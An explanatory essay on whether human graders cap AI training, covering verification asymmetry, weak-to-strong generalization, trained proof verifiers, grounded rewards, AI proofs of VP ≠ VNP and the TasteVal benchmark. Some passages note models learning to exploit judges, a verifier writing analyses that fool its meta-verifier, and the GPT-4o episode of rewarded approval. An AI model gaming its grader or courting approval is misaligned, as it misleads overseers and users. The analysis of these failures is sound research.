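The second premise is weakest for tasks that are easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) calls this difference the asymmetry of verification.

Someone who couldn't solve a sudoku can check a completed grid in minutes by confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. A proof written in Lean is just as easy to check. A proof written in ordinary language can take an expert weeks to check, because the reader has to follow every step.

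Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei points out that checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and readers may still disagree about whether the argument is good. Research directions are even harder to judge. Wei's closest example is a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether this benefits people. A research direction may also fail because it was poorly executed, and nobody sees what the rejected alternatives would have produced.

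Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key or a good set of tests, a computer can grade thousands of attempts in seconds. But someone has to prepare the key or the tests first, and an answer key exists only for problems that someone has already solved.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiability depends on five properties: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checks, the ability to run many checks at once, little noise, and scores that rank solutions by degree. Wei expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that has all five. The evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to check and AI has solved most of them. But Wei notes that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so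 the record supports the law for tasks that are easy to check but provides little evidence about other tasks.

Training can also make essays harder to check, because it favors mistakes that the judge misses. Sudoku doesn't have this problem, because the check catches every mistake.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The first premise has exceptions too. A model brings its earlier knowledge to training, so it may learn something better than the labels it receives. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a weak model standing in for human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered:

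$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, the weakest supervisors brought almost no gain. On reward modeling, where students had to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred, they recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even with a supervisor not much weaker than they were. The reward-modeling result is the most relevant to training on human preferences, where a reward model supplies the score.

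Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak labels bring out abilities the strong model already has rather than teach it the task. When the supervisor was much weaker, students often improved at first, then began reproducing its errors before finishing one pass through the data. In principle, a student that fit unlimited labels perfectly would be no better than its supervisor. GPT-4's pre-training data also included plenty of human-level work. The researchers acknowledge that abilities beyond the human level may be harder to bring out this way.

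*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) later extended the method to agents. Strong models trained on a weak model's recorded attempts at tasks such as online shopping again outperformed the weak model.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), published by Anthropic in April 2026, reports a much larger recovery on a preference task. Two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a pair of small Qwen models and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. Calculating that figure requires the true labels, which a developer with only weak supervision wouldn't have. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's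 production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

### A grader that improves with the model

Another approach is to raise the limit that a grader places on a model by training the grader too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to proofs in ordinary language, which answer keys can't grade.

Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fatally flawed. Reinforcement learning trained a verifier, a model that judges proofs, to write an analysis and predict the score. Its reward was one minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

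The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. So mathematicians also rated its analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. When the team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also used in the reward, some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly but that are no better.

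The team then trained a proof writer against the verifier. The writer also had to assess its own proof, and that assessment made up 24% of its reward. If a proof deserves 0, the writer receives 0.24 for scoring it 0 with a sound analysis, and nothing for giving it a perfect score.

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new labels to keep up. DeepSeek got them with extra computing:

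1. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier examines every analysis that reports a flaw, several times over, and a majority decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the harshest analyses hold up, the proof gets their score. If no reported flaw holds up, it gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the dataset.

If one analysis has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. Training on the resulting labels can then teach the verifier to catch, in a single analysis, flaws that used to take many. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

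The method lets a verifier improve beyond what it can catch in a single reading. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw, 64 readings won't reveal it either, and the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as perfect. Two automated rounds are too few to show whether such errors would build up.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's judgments. However, the results required a great deal of search. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, analyzed each 64 times, and wrote 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds.

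### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that for agents to surpass human graders, training must stop relying on the graders' advance judgements. When an expert rates an agent's plan before anyone has carried it out, the agent can't learn strategies that the expert undervalues, which they call an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. A grounded reward instead measures what happened after the agent acted. People can still provide this kind of reward, for example by reporting on a cake after eating it rather than judging its recipe.

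Their precedent is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. A Go master grading its moves one at a time might have marked down the unfamiliar ones, but the final result of the game rewarded them if they helped to win. This answers the second premise, because the outcome can favor a good strategy that no grader recognizes.

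Go is an unusually favorable case, though, because a computer can simulate the game exactly and play it very quickly, and winning is the whole goal. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing agents didn't progress to open-ended problems with less clearly defined rewards. They also expect real-world trials, such as drug trials, to slow progress because they take time. Each trial also costs money, and a policy that learns from trial and error may need thousands of them.

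Someone also has to choose what to measure. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could earn reward from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. Some drugs lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, so that signal alone could reward the wrong advice. To address this, they propose a reward function that combines several signals and adapts to the user's feedback. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain which observations should count or which signal should take priority when two conflict. User satisfaction is also the final objective in this arrangement, and the GPT-4o episode showed how rewarding approval can reinforce the wrong behavior. Grounded rewards remove the limit on which strategies a model can discover, but the choice of goal still depends on human judgement.

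### New theorems

Mathematics with machine-checked proofs avoids most of these difficulties because the check is fast and exact and the goal is easy to state. AI systems surpassed the human record in this area in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an arithmetic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, within about four hours of each other.

Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) uses two formulas for a square table of numbers to explain the problem. Both multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and combine the products from every possible choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the rest. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but a well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has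 no comparable shortcut.

For more than 40 years, the best proven minimum number of steps for computing an m-by-m permanent was on the order of m² log m, according to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The new proofs raise that minimum above every polynomial. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur's view that the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, and also mentions the earlier AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

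No human proof of VP ≠ VNP existed for the models to copy or for a grader to compare theirs with. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files. Lean checks every step, so people only have to confirm that the formal theorem is the intended one, which is far less work than finding the proof. So where checking is exact, neither the grader's ability nor the best human solution limits what a model can achieve.

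These proofs don't show how much of the achievement came from training, because a finished proof looks the same whether the model learned to write it in training or found it by making many attempts. The blog essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a problem whose solution can be checked directly from a set of practice problems with known answers. Practice problems can provide rewards that change a model's weights. If the target problem itself is checkable, the model can also write many attempts at it and keep one that passes, with no change in its weights.

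A developer could separate the effect of training from the effect of search by giving differently trained models the same amount of search. AlphaProof offers some evidence of this kind, since its earlier versions solved fewer problems even with much more search. The VP ≠ VNP proofs have no such comparison, so they are better evidence of what a model and a checker can do together than of what reinforcement learning taught the model.

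### Research judgement

Research usually lacks an exact check, but parts of it can be measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark measures experiment design and interpretation on eight AI research tasks. The tested model chooses the experiments, and a fixed coding model runs them, with a limit of 40 hours on one GPU. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

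The main measure is how much computing the models and the experts each need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have risen much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models are therefore improving faster at matching expert results with less computing than at exceeding those results.

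The tasks are deliberately easy to verify, with a clear metric and quick scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric and the validation data on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had seen the metric, so the lower figure probably understates how well the model would compare with people working under the same conditions.

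None of 540 final submissions by the models contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so novelty doesn't separate models from people on tasks of this size. Models and experts differed more clearly in how they handled chance. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

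TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, which might take years to score reliably. Jaffe and Sherburn mention another benchmark, TASTE, which tests research judgement before the results are known but scores it against experts' preferences. Training on those scores would be quick, but it would teach a model the experts' taste, including their mistakes.
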